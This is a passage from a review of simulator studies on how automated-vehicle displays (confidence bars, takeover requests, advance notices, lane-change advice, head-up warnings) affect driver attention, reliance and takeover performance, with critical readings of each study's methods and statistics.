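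How soon drivers look up is a poor measure of how soon they take over. In three of the six drop-outs, Gaspar and colleagues blanked the tablet 0.3 seconds before the takeover request. Drivers looked up sooner than when the tablet stayed on but took control later.

Each driver also experienced two silent failures, in which the car drifted just as far. Only one of the 60 drivers took over in time both times. In 63 of the 120 silent failures, drivers looked up only after the simulator had jerked the car back into its lane. Afterwards, drivers rated how likely they would have been to take over without an alert, and their average rating was near the middle of a seven-point scale.

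This experiment cannot show whether a reassuring bar makes silent failures worse. Almost no drivers caught the failure even without the bar, so there was little room for it to do extra harm. Those drivers had an icon and a request that had worked every time so far, and that was apparently enough for them to stop checking the road.

### When drivers waited for the request

*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* (He, Kanaan and Donmez, 2021) reports the experiment most directly relevant to over-reliance. It examined whether drivers anticipated a problem, whereas earlier studies mostly examined how drivers respond to one.

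They recruited 24 experienced drivers, with at least eight years on a full licence, and 24 novices with less than three years' driving. The car was again a Level 2 vehicle, with lane keeping and cruise control that could brake at no more than 0.3 g. Drivers could earn a bonus by doing a word-matching task on a screen beside them. Each driver used one of three displays, with 16 people per display, half of them novices.

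The baseline display showed only whether the automation was on. The second, a capability display with takeover requests, laid up to four green bars across the image of the road ahead. Four bars meant that the cruise control could handle the car in front stopping instantly. Three meant it could handle braking of up to 0.8 g, and fewer bars meant lower limits, down to 0.4 g. If the car in front braked and the system could handle it, the bars turned orange. If it could not, they turned red, a brake symbol appeared and three beeps sounded. The third display added to the second a small diagram of the surrounding traffic in the corner of the windscreen, showing the relevant vehicles, their likely paths and the points where they might conflict.

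The drives contained four situations that a good driver could anticipate. In one, a line of four cars was catching up with a slow tractor on a bend. The cars braked one after another, starting from the front, so a driver who noticed had plenty of time before the brake lights directly ahead came on. In another, a car in the right-hand lane was closing on a slow truck and seemed likely to pull out. Each situation had two versions, one that the automation could handle and one that would end in a collision unless the driver intervened. The takeover request came only when the event began, for instance when the brake lights directly ahead came on, so a driver who waited for it lost the extra time that the earlier cues offered.

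Three raters watched videos of the drivers' hands and feet. They looked for actions before the event, such as braking or lowering the cruise speed, and for preparation, such as moving a foot towards the pedal. They did not know which drivers were experienced, but the videos also showed the forward view, so they could probably tell which display was in use.

With the capability display, drivers took no early action in any of their 128 encounters, though some prepared and then waited for the takeover request. The odds that a driver would act or prepare early were 3.8 times as high with the baseline display as with the capability display. Adding the traffic diagram raised those odds to 2.6 times those with the baseline display.

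The eye-tracking data fit this pattern. Drivers with the capability display took the longest to look at cues to the upcoming situation, such as a tractor or truck, and spent the least time looking at them. When these cues came into view, the other two groups cut back on the word task. Drivers with the capability display then spent a larger share of their time looking at the word task than either of the other groups.

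He and colleagues measured safety by the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead, in seconds at the driver's own speed. When the driver had to intervene, gaps were longest with the traffic diagram and shortest with the baseline. Gaps with the capability display were narrowly but significantly longer than with the baseline. When the automation could cope alone, gaps were shortest with the capability display. So the takeover request made up for the missing anticipation in an emergency. There were 17 collisions in 384 encounters, too few to compare the displays.

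He and colleagues think this may have been over-reliance, based on the drivers' glances and lack of early action. Time with the automation on could not serve as evidence, because they had told everyone to use the automation as much as possible and to take over only when necessary. Drivers kept the cruise control on for 91% of the time and the steering for 97%. Waiting for a request was defensible given those instructions and the fact that the request never failed. But it left these drivers with smaller gaps than the group with the traffic diagram, and they would have had nothing to fall back on if a request had not come.

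A larger problem is that the capability bars and the requests always appeared together, so the experiment cannot show which of the two made drivers wait. The silent failures in Iowa suggest that the requests did, since drivers there had stopped watching the road without any capability information. He and colleagues rightly state their finding for the combination. It still matters for design because a car on sale would probably combine them too.

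The traffic diagram may have helped by giving drivers a reason to think about the road. Drivers with the diagram did not look at the cues significantly more than the baseline group, but they prepared more often, so they seem to have understood more of what they saw. Experienced drivers gained most from the diagram, keeping longer gaps than both experienced drivers with either of the other displays and novices with the same diagram. Novices with the diagram did take fewer long glances at the word task.

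Drivers were more satisfied with the automation when it had the capability display than when it had the traffic diagram added. Their trust was 1.6 points above the baseline on a seven-point scale with the capability display, compared with 0.9 points with the diagram. A manufacturer that chose between the two based on customer ratings would therefore select the display that made drivers less watchful.

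Trust ratings are not much of a guide elsewhere in these experiments either. Both of Hopkins's displays raised trust. In Iowa, drivers without a bar reported more trust and comfort than those with one, perhaps because they never saw the automation's confidence drop and recover. A display's effect on trust seems to depend largely on how much it reveals about the automation's difficulties.

### Why a display that is usually right can replace watching the road

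The effect can occur even when the driver acts sensibly. In the earlier example, the driver needs to intervene on ten of 1,000 stretches of road, and the warning catches nine of the ten. Suppose, for illustration, that looking up to check the road takes the driver 5 units of effort and saves 1,000 units if the automation is about to fail.

Without a display, the chance that a given stretch needs intervention is 1%, so a look is worth 10 units on average and the driver should check. When a display shows no warning, the chance falls to about one in 940, so a look is worth only about 1 unit and the driver should go back to the film. The better the display, the less each look is worth, until the driver leaves the monitoring, as well as the driving, to the system. Nobody is then watching the road during the one in ten failures that the display misses.

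If a failure is serious enough, the driver should keep checking however good the display is. At a loss of 10,000 units, for example, a look during a quiet stretch is again worth more than 10 units. This is roughly the argument for requiring Level 2 drivers to supervise throughout. But drivers feel the effort of looking up every time, while the loss is so rare that most will never experience it.

Drivers also have no good way to find out how often a display misses a failure. Each person in He and colleagues' experiment met four situations that required action. A display that misses one failure in ten still has a 66% chance of catching four in a row, so a driver who has seen it work four times can hardly tell it from a perfect one. Research on automation in general suggests that steady good performance makes people less vigilant. Gaspar and colleagues cite work by Parasuraman and colleagues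 in which people monitored automation poorly when its reliability was high and constant, but not when its reliability varied.

On this account, adding information about the road works better than adding information about the automation because the driver can compare it with the view ahead. Seppelt and Lee's shape allowed some comparison, since it moved with the car in front. A bar that shows only confidence allows none, so it would not look wrong if it stayed high by mistake.

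### A confidence bar that never moved

A Dutch experiment shows how much a high reading can reassure people even when it adds no new information. In *Evaluating two automation feedback aids' influence on the acceptance of automated truck merging systems*, de Jonge (2019), then a master's student at Delft, had 41 people sit in a truck simulator and watch videos of an automated truck joining a motorway. They could not steer or brake, but could press a key to abort the merge if it seemed unsafe. De Jonge excluded five participants who had felt no vulnerability, leaving 36 people and 432 merges.

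Participants had no aid for a third of the merges, a confidence bar for another third, and an overhead view of the truck and nearby traffic for the rest. The bar stayed at 95% throughout every merge. Participants had seen it move only once, in an introductory video that ended in a crash, so they had some reason to take a high reading as a good sign. Of the 144 merges in each condition, they aborted 22 with no aid, 13 with the bar and 6 with the overhead view. Of these 41 aborts, 36 came when the truck was merging into the smaller of two gaps. Average trust was nearly the same in all three conditions.

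Every merge ended safely, so each abort was unnecessary and the bar appears to have reduced under-reliance. But a bar fixed at 95% would also have shown 95% before a collision, and no one tested whether people would still have pressed the key in that case. The same doubt applies to the view from above, although a viewer could at least have seen that a gap was too small.

The statistical evidence for the bar is also weaker than de Jonge's reported p-value of 0.019 suggests. The test treats the abort rate without an aid as known exactly. It also treats every merge as independent, although two participants aborted more than half of their merges and 19 aborted none. A standard comparison of 22 aborts in 144 merges without an aid and 13 in 144 with the bar gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.05. The drop from 22 aborts to 6 is much harder to attribute to chance.

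### How the scripts shaped the results

Drivers in these experiments had little time with the displays, and the researchers decided in advance how accurate each display would be.

| Experiment | Time with the display | What its warnings meant | Failures without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins | About 12 minutes | Every fall to the red line led to a failure | None |
| Gaspar and colleagues | About 40 minutes | A yellow bar led to a failure 6 times in 10 | 2 of 8 |
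| He and colleagues | About 24 minutes | Every takeover request was right | None |
| de Jonge | Under 4 minutes | The bar never fell during a merge | No failures |

Short exposure probably hides some of the harm. Gaspar and colleagues' drivers met a failure about every five minutes, which should have kept them suspicious of the automation. An owner might go for months without one, and *Bimodal Trust*, another simulator study, was motivated by the concern that long exposure to reliable automation leads people to respond poorly to its errors. Short exposure could also hide some of the benefit of displays that are hard to read at first. Novices might get more out of He and colleagues' traffic diagram after a few weeks than they did in 24 minutes.

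Scripted failures also repeat, and Hopkins had to use the same road for both of a driver's drives with a given type of failure. She acknowledges that drivers could have recognised the place. Participants knew they were in an experiment about automation, and several had practised takeovers minutes before. They were probably more alert than commuters, but any extra alertness did not protect the Iowa participants from the silent failures.

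The accuracy of the displays is the hardest thing to reproduce in a real car. Hopkins's bars began to fall well before the car veered off a straight road for no visible reason, because the simulator controlled when the car would veer. Software in a real car would have to detect the coming failure itself, and the failures that worry people most are not the ones it can detect half a minute ahead. The traffic diagram that did so well took each vehicle's position, speed and likely path straight from the simulator. He et al. note that a real version would depend heavily on cars and roadside equipment exchanging this information by radio.

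Hopkins, Gaspar and colleagues, He and colleagues, and de Jonge each tested their displays at a single level of accuracy. Their results therefore cannot show how many failures a display can miss before drivers would be safer without it.

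## Simulator experiments on advance notices and recommended actions

Drivers who see a falling bar must work out how to respond. Some more explicit displays give notice that a takeover request may be coming, and others recommend an action, such as braking or changing lanes. Their effects are often a few tenths of a second, which is hard to interpret without knowing how long drivers generally take to resume control.

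### How long takeovers take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on handing control back to the driver in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect this input when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves past 10% of its range. In a 2019 meta-analysis that the review draws on, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A few drivers usually take much longer than the rest, so a design that suits the average driver will leave some without enough time.

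Traffic can affect takeover time more than the display does. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and when the car would reach the hazard or the limit of what the automation can handle. Seven seconds is a common choice in experiments. Drivers who have more time tend to take over more slowly. Gold and colleagues (2013) measured average takeover times of 2.10 seconds with a five-second budget and 2.89 seconds with seven seconds, and the faster responses led to worse manoeuvres.

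Liang and colleagues propose that cars should predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

They calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, based on the budgets that earlier studies recommended. Of the eleven studies in their table, eight recommended the longest budget they had tested, or a longer one. The recommendations, which run from 5 to 15 seconds, therefore partly reflect which budgets the researchers happened to test, and so does the average buffer.

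If a takeover request comes very early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. An advance notice can avoid this problem by giving drivers more time to prepare without making them take over early.

### A notice to watch the road

In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested a notice they call a monitoring request. They analysed data from 38 people, who played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet in a simulated Level 3 car. In each of the two main drives, the car travelled through town at 50 km/h and passed five zebra crossings. At two of them, pedestrians stepped out from behind a bus stop or a truck.

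In one drive, a gong sounded 12 seconds before each crossing, a recorded voice said "Please monitor", and a yellow eye appeared on the dashboard. The automation kept driving. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request came seven seconds after the notice, five seconds before the car would hit them, and the automation switched off. If the crossing was empty, the notice ended once the car had passed. In the other drive, drivers received only the takeover request. Half the participants started with each version.

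The notice in effect turns a Level 3 car into a Level 2 car for a few seconds. It also requires much less from the software than Hopkins's bars would, because a car can find the next zebra crossing on a map.

Drivers looked up 1.85 seconds after the notice on average, and nobody took longer than 3.84 seconds. When the request came, they had their eyes on the road in 61 of 68 cases. In the other seven, they had looked up and then gone back to the game. With the notice, drivers put a hand on the wheel an average of 0.38 seconds before the request, while without it they did so 2.64 seconds after the request.

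| | Notice, then request | Request only | Notice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to first braking | 1.86 s | 2.30 s | 2.37 s |
| Average minimum time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s | 1.98 s |
| Collisions | 0 in 76 encounters | 1 in 75 | 3 in 38 |

The braking times are measured from when the first pedestrian became visible, which was also when any request came. The one collision with the request alone was deliberate, because the driver wanted to see whether the car would brake by itself. The averages exclude all four collisions.

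With the notice, drivers braked 0.44 seconds earlier. Lu and colleagues calculate that braking hard for that extra time slows the car by a further 13 km/h. The notice caused almost no unnecessary takeovers, since drivers braked at only one of the 114 crossings without pedestrians. Between crossings, they watched the road for about a sixth of the time with either system, so there is no sign that the notice made them less watchful. Drivers reported a lower workload with the notice, and 31 of the 38 preferred it.

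### When the request never came

The last column of the table comes from a final drive, which tested how much drivers had come to rely on the request. The first two crossings were empty. At the third, pedestrians stepped out after the notice, but no request followed. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, although their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. All three later said they had been expecting the request. With so few participants, the true collision rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 21%.

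The others braked about half a second later than they had at their second takeover request, although practice should have made them faster. Drivers in the study by He and colleagues had also waited for the request. Anyone judging by glance data would have counted all three drivers who crashed as attentive.

Lu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance on the request, which seems right. The comparison slightly favours the request, because the car slowed a little whenever a request switched the automation off and presumably did not slow when no request came. Drivers who had only the notice also braked almost as soon as drivers who had only the request (2.37 versus 2.30 seconds), though they had more practice by then.

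Every drive in the experiment had at least one of the two signals, so the experiment cannot show how much the notice helped when the request failed. It probably did help, because almost every driver in the Iowa experiment missed at least one silent failure, and those came without any notice. This comparison is only suggestive, since a car drifting out of its lane is a different hazard from a pedestrian.

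Two in five crossings had pedestrians, but on most real streets the great majority of crossings will be empty. Lu and colleagues cite Tijerina and colleagues (2017), who found a cry-wolf effect when drivers often received notices of reduced confidence that required no response. The 14-minute drives were too short to show whether a notice at every crossing would have the same effect.

### Earlier notices and different ways to deliver them

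*Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) tested a much earlier notice, given about 40 seconds before the takeover request. The request itself came about five seconds before a hazard such as a fallen tree or a broken-down car. CAWA stands for context-aware advisory warnings, which are delivered in a form that the driver's current activity should not block. Drivers playing a game on a phone received a text message, those watching a film felt the seat vibrate, those reading a book heard a voice, and those in conversation saw a message projected on the windscreen. All the notices that used words asked the driver to pay attention.

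Twenty people aged 18 to 32 drove the simulated Level 3 car twice, once with these tailored notices and once with notices that were always spoken, whatever they were doing. With the tailored notices, takeovers were significantly safer and drivers were more aware of the situation. Drivers also preferred the tailored notices and reported that they demanded less attention.

Every drive included a notice, so the experiment compares ways of delivering one and cannot show that a notice 40 seconds ahead is better than none. Participants who were reading heard a voice in both drives, so any advantage of tailored notices had to come from the other three activities. The car would also need cameras to detect what the driver is doing in order to tailor the notice.

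Some of Lu and colleagues' drivers had gone back to their game within seven seconds of a notice, and far more could do so in 40 seconds. A 40-second notice would also require the software to know about the fallen tree when the car was still about a kilometre away, at the speed implied by the five-second warning. Another vehicle or a traffic service would have to have reported the tree by then.

### Countdowns to a planned takeover

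Some takeovers can be foreseen from the route alone, such as when a car that can drive itself on motorways approaches its exit. Holländer and Pfleging (2018), in *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions in Automated Cars*, tested two ways of showing how much automated driving was left, a countdown in seconds and a bar that shrank with the remaining distance. Twenty-four people each made three short drives, one with the countdown, one with the bar and one with neither. They wrote messages, corrected an email or watched a video on a phone or a tablet, and the display appeared on the same screen. After about 90 seconds, beeps and a message on the windscreen told them to take over and leave the motorway.

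Drivers first steered, braked or accelerated an average of 2.78 seconds after the request, and neither display significantly changed this time. The paper's statistical test also gave no evidence that the displays improved a combined measure of lane-keeping, speed, response time and type of response (p = 1), although the paper concludes from this measure that they improved driving.

Countdowns may still be useful. The road was empty and drivers had ten seconds to respond, so they had little reason to hurry. A driver who knows exactly when the request will come can also sensibly use the whole time to finish an email. Response time does not measure this benefit, which may be the main one for planned takeovers.

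Eighteen of the 24 participants liked the bar best, and five preferred the countdown. Some said they could follow the bar out of the corner of an eye. Four had ignored the countdown completely, even though it was the more precise display, and two found that it put pressure on them.

### Advice on what to do after taking over

A driver who takes over quickly can still make the wrong move. In *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019) tested four interfaces that gave drivers progressively more help with the decision. Twenty-five people aged 19 to 36 played Angry Birds in a simulated Level 3 car travelling at 110 km/h. As the car approached a much slower vehicle, it issued a takeover request 12 seconds before the projected collision.

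A line of faster cars was approaching in the left lane. In half the encounters these cars were 165 metres behind, which gave the driver about 15 seconds to overtake the slow vehicle before they arrived. In the other half they were 50 metres behind, so the driver had to brake and let them pass.

All four interfaces used a vibrating seat as the takeover request, and three added graphics over the view of the road:

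- Vibration only, which told drivers to take over but nothing else.
- A blue sphere around the slow vehicle, which pointed out the reason for the request.
- A "carpet", which covered the left lane in green if it was free, or a red barrier along the lane line if it was not.
- An arrow, which was green and pointed left when the driver should change lanes, or red and pointed backwards when the driver should brake.

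The carpet shows drivers an assessment of the situation, while the arrow recommends an action. Drivers had to take over, so the advice concerned the manoeuvre, not who should drive. Eriksson and colleagues counted a response as correct if the driver overtook before the faster cars arrived when there was room, or waited for all of them to pass when there was not.

| Interface | Correct when drivers should brake | Correct when drivers should change lanes | Braked when there was room to change lanes | Median time to change lanes when there was room |
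|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | 77% | 96% | 12% | 6.97 s |
| Sphere | 79% | 87% | 33% | 6.65 s |
| Carpet | 85% | 100% | 3% | 5.54 s |
| Arrow | 84% | 100% | 7% | 5.54 s |

The graphics helped drivers when they had to choose what to do, but did not make them react sooner. With every interface, the typical driver had a hand on the wheel about two seconds after the request. Eriksson and colleagues had predicted this, because grabbing the wheel takes little thought. With the carpet or the arrow, drivers then changed lanes almost one and a half seconds sooner than with vibration alone. Measuring only the time to the first action would not have shown this benefit.

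The evidence that drivers chose better is weaker than the evidence that they chose faster. Each percentage in the table comes from 75 encounters, so the rise from 77% to 85% when braking was the right response is only six more correct responses. The paper reports no significance test for this rise, and a simple comparison of the two rates gives a p-value of about 0.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

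The harm from the sphere is harder to dismiss, because drivers braked unnecessarily in a third of the encounters where they could have overtaken, nearly three times as often as with no graphics. They may have taken the sphere as a sign of danger. It showed where the problem was, which they could already see, but gave no information about the left lane, which the decision depended on. The carpet provided that information and worked about as well as the arrow. This is some evidence that the right information can be as useful as a recommendation, at least when there are only two options.

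Drivers pulled out in front of the faster cars in 16% of the encounters where the red arrow correctly indicated that they should brake. Other drivers may have followed the arrow without checking whether it was right. About two seconds after the request to brake, drivers with the arrow had their heads turned towards the road ahead more than drivers with vibration alone. They may have felt less need to check the left lane, or they may have been looking at the arrow. Eriksson and colleagues never gave wrong advice, so they could not find out how many drivers would have followed an arrow into an occupied lane.

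### Measuring the choice without the driving

These experiments mostly measure how well drivers carry out a takeover they must make. Judging how well drivers respond to advice they are free to refuse requires a standard for a good choice. The expected-cost rule provides one if the costs are known. In their 2025 experiments on manoeuvre advice, Zhang and colleagues used people's ratings instead of costs.

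The researchers asked 315 people in China to rate combinations of a suggestion and a response from −10 to 10, by how much safety or time the driver would gain or lose. The raters assumed the suggestion was right. The average ratings below are for one of the three situations, a junction where the automation might detect a vehicle in the driver's blind spot.

| | Automation suggests avoiding | Automation suggests not avoiding |
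|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Driver does not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

Real suggestions are sometimes wrong, so the measure weights the ratings by the automation's accuracy:

gain from a choice = p × R + (1 − p) × R′

- p is the stated accuracy of the automation.
- R is the rating of the driver's choice if the suggestion is right.
- R′ is the rating of the same choice if the suggestion is wrong, which is the rating it has in the other column.

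The Actual Achieved Gain is the total of these gains over all of a driver's choices. The Optimal Perceived Gain is the total the driver would have reached by always making the highest-scoring choice. The gap between them measures how far the driver fell short of that optimum.

If the automation is 90% accurate and suggests not avoiding, a driver who carries on scores 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96), or about 2.1. A driver who avoids anyway scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57, or about 0.8, so following the suggestion is better. At 60% accuracy, carrying on scores about 0.1 and avoiding scores about 2.4, so avoiding is better regardless of what the automation suggests. The better choice changes at an accuracy of about 79%.

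In the first of two experiments, 54 people watched a simulated drive on a monitor. Before each trial, a voice announced that the system's recognition accuracy was 60%, 90% or 99%. It later gave a suggestion about avoiding a collision, overtaking or choosing a route. The display then froze until the participant pressed one of two keys, so the experiment measured participants' choices and not their driving. Participants never learned whether they had chosen well.

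With no time limit, participants' gain averaged 15.4% below the optimum. They followed suggestions more often when the stated accuracy was higher, but always at a rate below that accuracy. Based on the survey ratings, the best policy at 90% or 99% accuracy was to follow every suggestion in all three situations, so participants relied too little on good advice.

The second experiment, also with 54 people, kept the stated accuracy at 90% and limited the time to decide.

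| Time allowed | Shortfall from the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 48.8% |
| 1.5 s | 38.4% |
| 2.5 s | 24.4% |

The trend is clear, but the 3.5 seconds that Zhang and colleagues give as enough time is the average that people took when they had no limit, not a tested threshold. No one tested a limit longer than 2.5 seconds. The paper also defines decision time both from the end of the spoken suggestion and from the start of the takeover request, so it is unclear whether the 3.5 seconds includes listening.

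Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall under time pressure partly to excessive caution and partly to blindly following suggestions. Only excessive caution fits their formula, because at 90% accuracy a person who followed every suggestion would have reached the optimum.

The standard itself is also open to doubt. Its ratings are survey averages, so a participant who cared more about safety than the typical rater would lose points for a choice that was right by their own values. Some ratings are also odd. Raters gave 0.55 to overtaking against the automation's advice and −2.74 to ignoring its advice to overtake, although only the first could cause a crash.

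Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve people's choices with three beeps. In some trials the beeps sounded only in situations where earlier participants had tended to choose badly, in others they always sounded, and in others they never did. Participants achieved 79% of the optimal gain with selective beeps, about 41% with constant beeps and 29% with none. Selective alerts are a sensible idea, and one participant said that constant beeping made them indifferent. But only eight people took part, and the 29% without beeps is far below any result in the earlier experiments, even when those participants had only half a second to decide. The results are therefore not a reliable guide to how much selective beeps improve choices.

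### Recommending, asking and announcing in a traffic jam

Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, let people choose who should drive and then carry out the choice. Forty drivers aged 22 to 69 used a moving simulator of a Level 3 car in Japan. The car was travelling at 60 km/h when it reached a jam moving at 20 km/h, while traffic in the next lane still flowed at 60. Each driver met this situation with four designs:

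- Display only: the car slowed down and followed the jam, and a display drew attention to the traffic.
- Recommendation: the car did the same, but a message also advised the driver to take over and overtake.
- Approval: the car offered to overtake by itself if the driver pressed a button within six seconds.
- Veto: the car announced that it would overtake in six seconds unless the driver pressed a button to stop it.

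Drivers could also take the wheel at any time. Of the four, only the recommendation advises a change of driver, which makes it a control recommendation. The veto design is barely advisory, because the car acts if the driver does nothing.

| Design | Drivers who took over | Car overtook by itself | Stayed behind the jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display only | 36 | Not possible | 6 |
| Recommendation | 37 | Not possible | 3 |
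| Approval | 2 | 36 | 2 |
| Veto | 12 | 25 | 6 |

The recommendation made almost no difference to whether drivers took over, since 36 of the 40 did so without it. The number who changed lanes rose from 34 to 37. Muslim and colleagues report a chi-square statistic of 10.1 and a p-value of 0.61 for this difference, which cannot both be right. The counts suggest a p-value of about 0.3, so the conclusion that the effect was not significant still holds.

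Drivers moved out of the slow lane significantly sooner with the recommendation than with the display alone. They also spent less time with the automation on, an average of 278 seconds per drive instead of 308. The recommendation would look like a success if only takeover speed were measured, but nearly all of the drivers would have made the same choice without it.

When the car could overtake by itself, drivers' decisions depended heavily on how it involved them. Thirty-six drivers pressed a button to approve the manoeuvre when the car needed their approval, but 15 pressed the button to cancel it when the car would otherwise go ahead. People often accept the default, but many here overrode it. They explained that six seconds was too short to decide whether to cancel while faster cars were passing.

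Everyone who changed lanes by hand first looked in the right-hand mirror for at least two seconds, but 11 drivers using the approval design pressed the button without looking in it. Six drivers using the veto design did not look before the car moved out. Muslim and colleagues argue that drivers trusted the approval design more because they could confirm that the next lane was safe, but nearly a third of those who approved had not looked in the mirror. In pairwise tests, they also found no significant difference in trust or acceptance between the approval and veto designs.

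These drivers had a free choice and real driving to do, but the experiment had no correct answer to compare their choices with. Overtaking the jam saved time but was riskier than waiting behind it. The average gap to the nearest car in the next lane was 1.12 seconds with the display alone and 0.83 seconds with the recommendation, both well below the three seconds that Muslim and colleagues give as the recommended gap. The drivers who ignored the advice and waited may have made the better decision.

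## What visual warnings alone can and cannot do

A visual warning can't help a driver who doesn't look at it. When the bar drops in the roadworks, the driver has to look at it, read how far it has fallen, connect that with the yellow lines ahead, decide whether to take over, and steer or brake in time. Drivers in experiments have failed at each of these steps. A chime or a vibrating seat can help get drivers to look, but the other steps depend on the information in the warning and on what drivers already believe about the car.

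### Looking at the warning

The silent bar in the Iowa experiment did not clearly speed up takeovers unless a chime came with it. The position of a visual warning also matters, at least for some drivers. In one of the two experiments in *Your Interface, Your Control*, 29 people searched for shapes or typed city names on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. Seven seconds before the car would have hit an obstacle, a warning icon appeared either in the driver's line of sight, as on a head-up display, or on a second tablet 30 cm to the right of the steering wheel. Takeover time ran from the warning until the driver pressed a button on the wheel.

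The researchers sorted the drivers into two groups by their gaze. One group of 14 took longer looks at the road, missed four requests, and responded to both displays in about 2.75 seconds. The other 15 drivers were more absorbed in their task and missed 14 requests, 12 of them on the tablet beside the wheel. When they did respond, they took 2.45 seconds with the head-up display and 2.81 seconds with the tablet. Counting each missed request as seven seconds widens that gap from 0.37 to 1.06 seconds, so the head-up display helped these drivers mainly by getting them to notice the request. The two groups overlap considerably and are probably better understood as two ends of a range than as two types of driver.

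The paper proposes that cars adapt their takeover requests to the situation. It suggests head-up displays and long time budgets for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and head-down displays and short budgets for hazardous takeovers in simple ones. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the 12 missed requests. Neither experiment tested these combinations. The experiment that compared displays always involved a hazard and a seven-second budget, and the one that compared budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds had no hazards and used only one display position.

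A designer could instead put the display next to whatever the driver is watching. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* with 215 people in a simulated Level 3 car. The researchers showed participants a film of a real 14-minute drive while short documentaries played on a head-up display. Eighteen experts had rated the drive from moment to moment, and their average rating served as the car's uncertainty.

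One group had only the documentaries. For a second group, bars on either side of the picture grew and turned from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose. For a third, the words "check environment" replaced the picture whenever uncertainty passed a threshold, while the soundtrack continued. The fourth had both the bars and the interruptions.

| Group | Average time looking at the video display | Part of that time when uncertainty was low or medium |
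|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

The bars alone did not get people to look at the road more. The group with bars spent 39 seconds longer on the video than the group without them, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range is from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more, so the paper's statement that the bars had negative effects is too strong. The paper's other evidence is a recording with each group's gaze laid over the road. The first author watched it in slow motion and saw the group with bars look late at a pedestrian who seemed about to cross. He knew which group he was judging because the bars were visible in the recording.

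Interrupting the video, which is also a purely visual signal, did work. Both groups with interruptions looked at the video significantly less, even during the calm stretches when it was playing for everyone. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the bars left drivers with the burden of deciding whether to stop watching, and that the interruptions removed it. Usability ratings were about the same in all four groups, so drivers seem not to have minded the interruptions much.

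However, nobody had to take over during the drive, and in Iowa, blanking the tablet made drivers look up sooner but take control later. The groups with interruptions were also no better at spotting the signs they had to watch for along the road. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that because the display was partly transparent, the eye tracker could not tell whether a person was watching the documentary or looking through it at the traffic.

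### Reading the warning and linking it to the road

A driver may notice a warning and still not have time to read it. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) had 40 people aged 39 to 65 drive a simulated Level 2 car in three sessions over three weeks. Some had a basic visual display that showed only which systems were on. The others had a multimodal display. A cloud on the instrument panel turned yellow as the automation approached a limit, then grew and turned red. An icon and a few words showed the cause and what the driver should do. When the automation handed back control, these drivers also heard a series of falling notes and felt jolts in the steering wheel.

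The first and last sessions included a 30-minute test drive with 20 events. Four of these made the automatic steering cut out: a sharp bend, a traffic jam, a patch of fog and a stretch with erased lane markings. The table compares drivers with the multimodal display and drivers with the basic one.

| Situation | How long the warning was visible | Looked more at the instrument panel beforehand | Knew more about the automation's limits | Drove better afterwards |
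|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | 20 s | Yes | Yes | No |
| Traffic jam | 8 s | No | Yes | No |
| Fog | 3 s | No | No | Yes |
| Erased markings | 3 s | Yes | No | No |

Drivers learned more from the multimodal display only where it gave them at least eight seconds, which fits Monsaingeon and colleagues' explanation that three seconds was too short to take in an icon and a text. But the evidence for learning is thin, because the groups differed significantly on only two of twelve questions, each with a p-value of about 0.03. If the display had no effect and the questions were independent, the chance of two or more significant differences would still be about 12%.

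Knowing about a limit did not make people drive better when they reached it. In the bends, drivers with the multimodal display had looked at the warning and knew more about the limit, but they strayed from the lane centre about as much as the others. Practice helped more consistently. After the markings disappeared, drivers in both groups averaged 1.42 metres off centre in the first test drive and 1.07 metres in the last.

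In fog, unusually, drivers with the multimodal display stayed closer to the centre of the lane (0.29 metres off, compared with 0.43), although they had looked at the panel no more than the other drivers. One sentence in the paper swaps the two groups, but its table and conclusions agree on this direction. Monsaingeon and colleagues think these drivers saw the coloured cloud in their peripheral vision. The notes and the jolts in the wheel could explain the result just as well, since neither requires a driver to look away from the road. Neither explanation accounts for why the display did not help where the markings were missing.

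Between the two test drives, trust rose by a median of one point on a ten-point scale with the multimodal display, compared with no change for the basic display. This rise is a concern because driving hardly improved, and He and colleagues suspected over-reliance with their capability display. Displays of uncertainty do not always raise trust. Gerber and colleagues point out that trust rose with Beller's uncertain face but fell with Helldin's uncertainty scale.

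Monsaingeon's cloud came with a picture of the bend or the fog, but many displays leave drivers to work out what the warning refers to. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) notes that abstract symbols may hide the source of the uncertainty. A driver who sees a bar fall in clear weather, for example, has to search the whole scene for a reason. Drawing the reason onto the scene can increase drivers' mental load, however. The same paper cites work in which showing the predicted paths of other road users had this effect.

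### Seeing the hazard and still not acting

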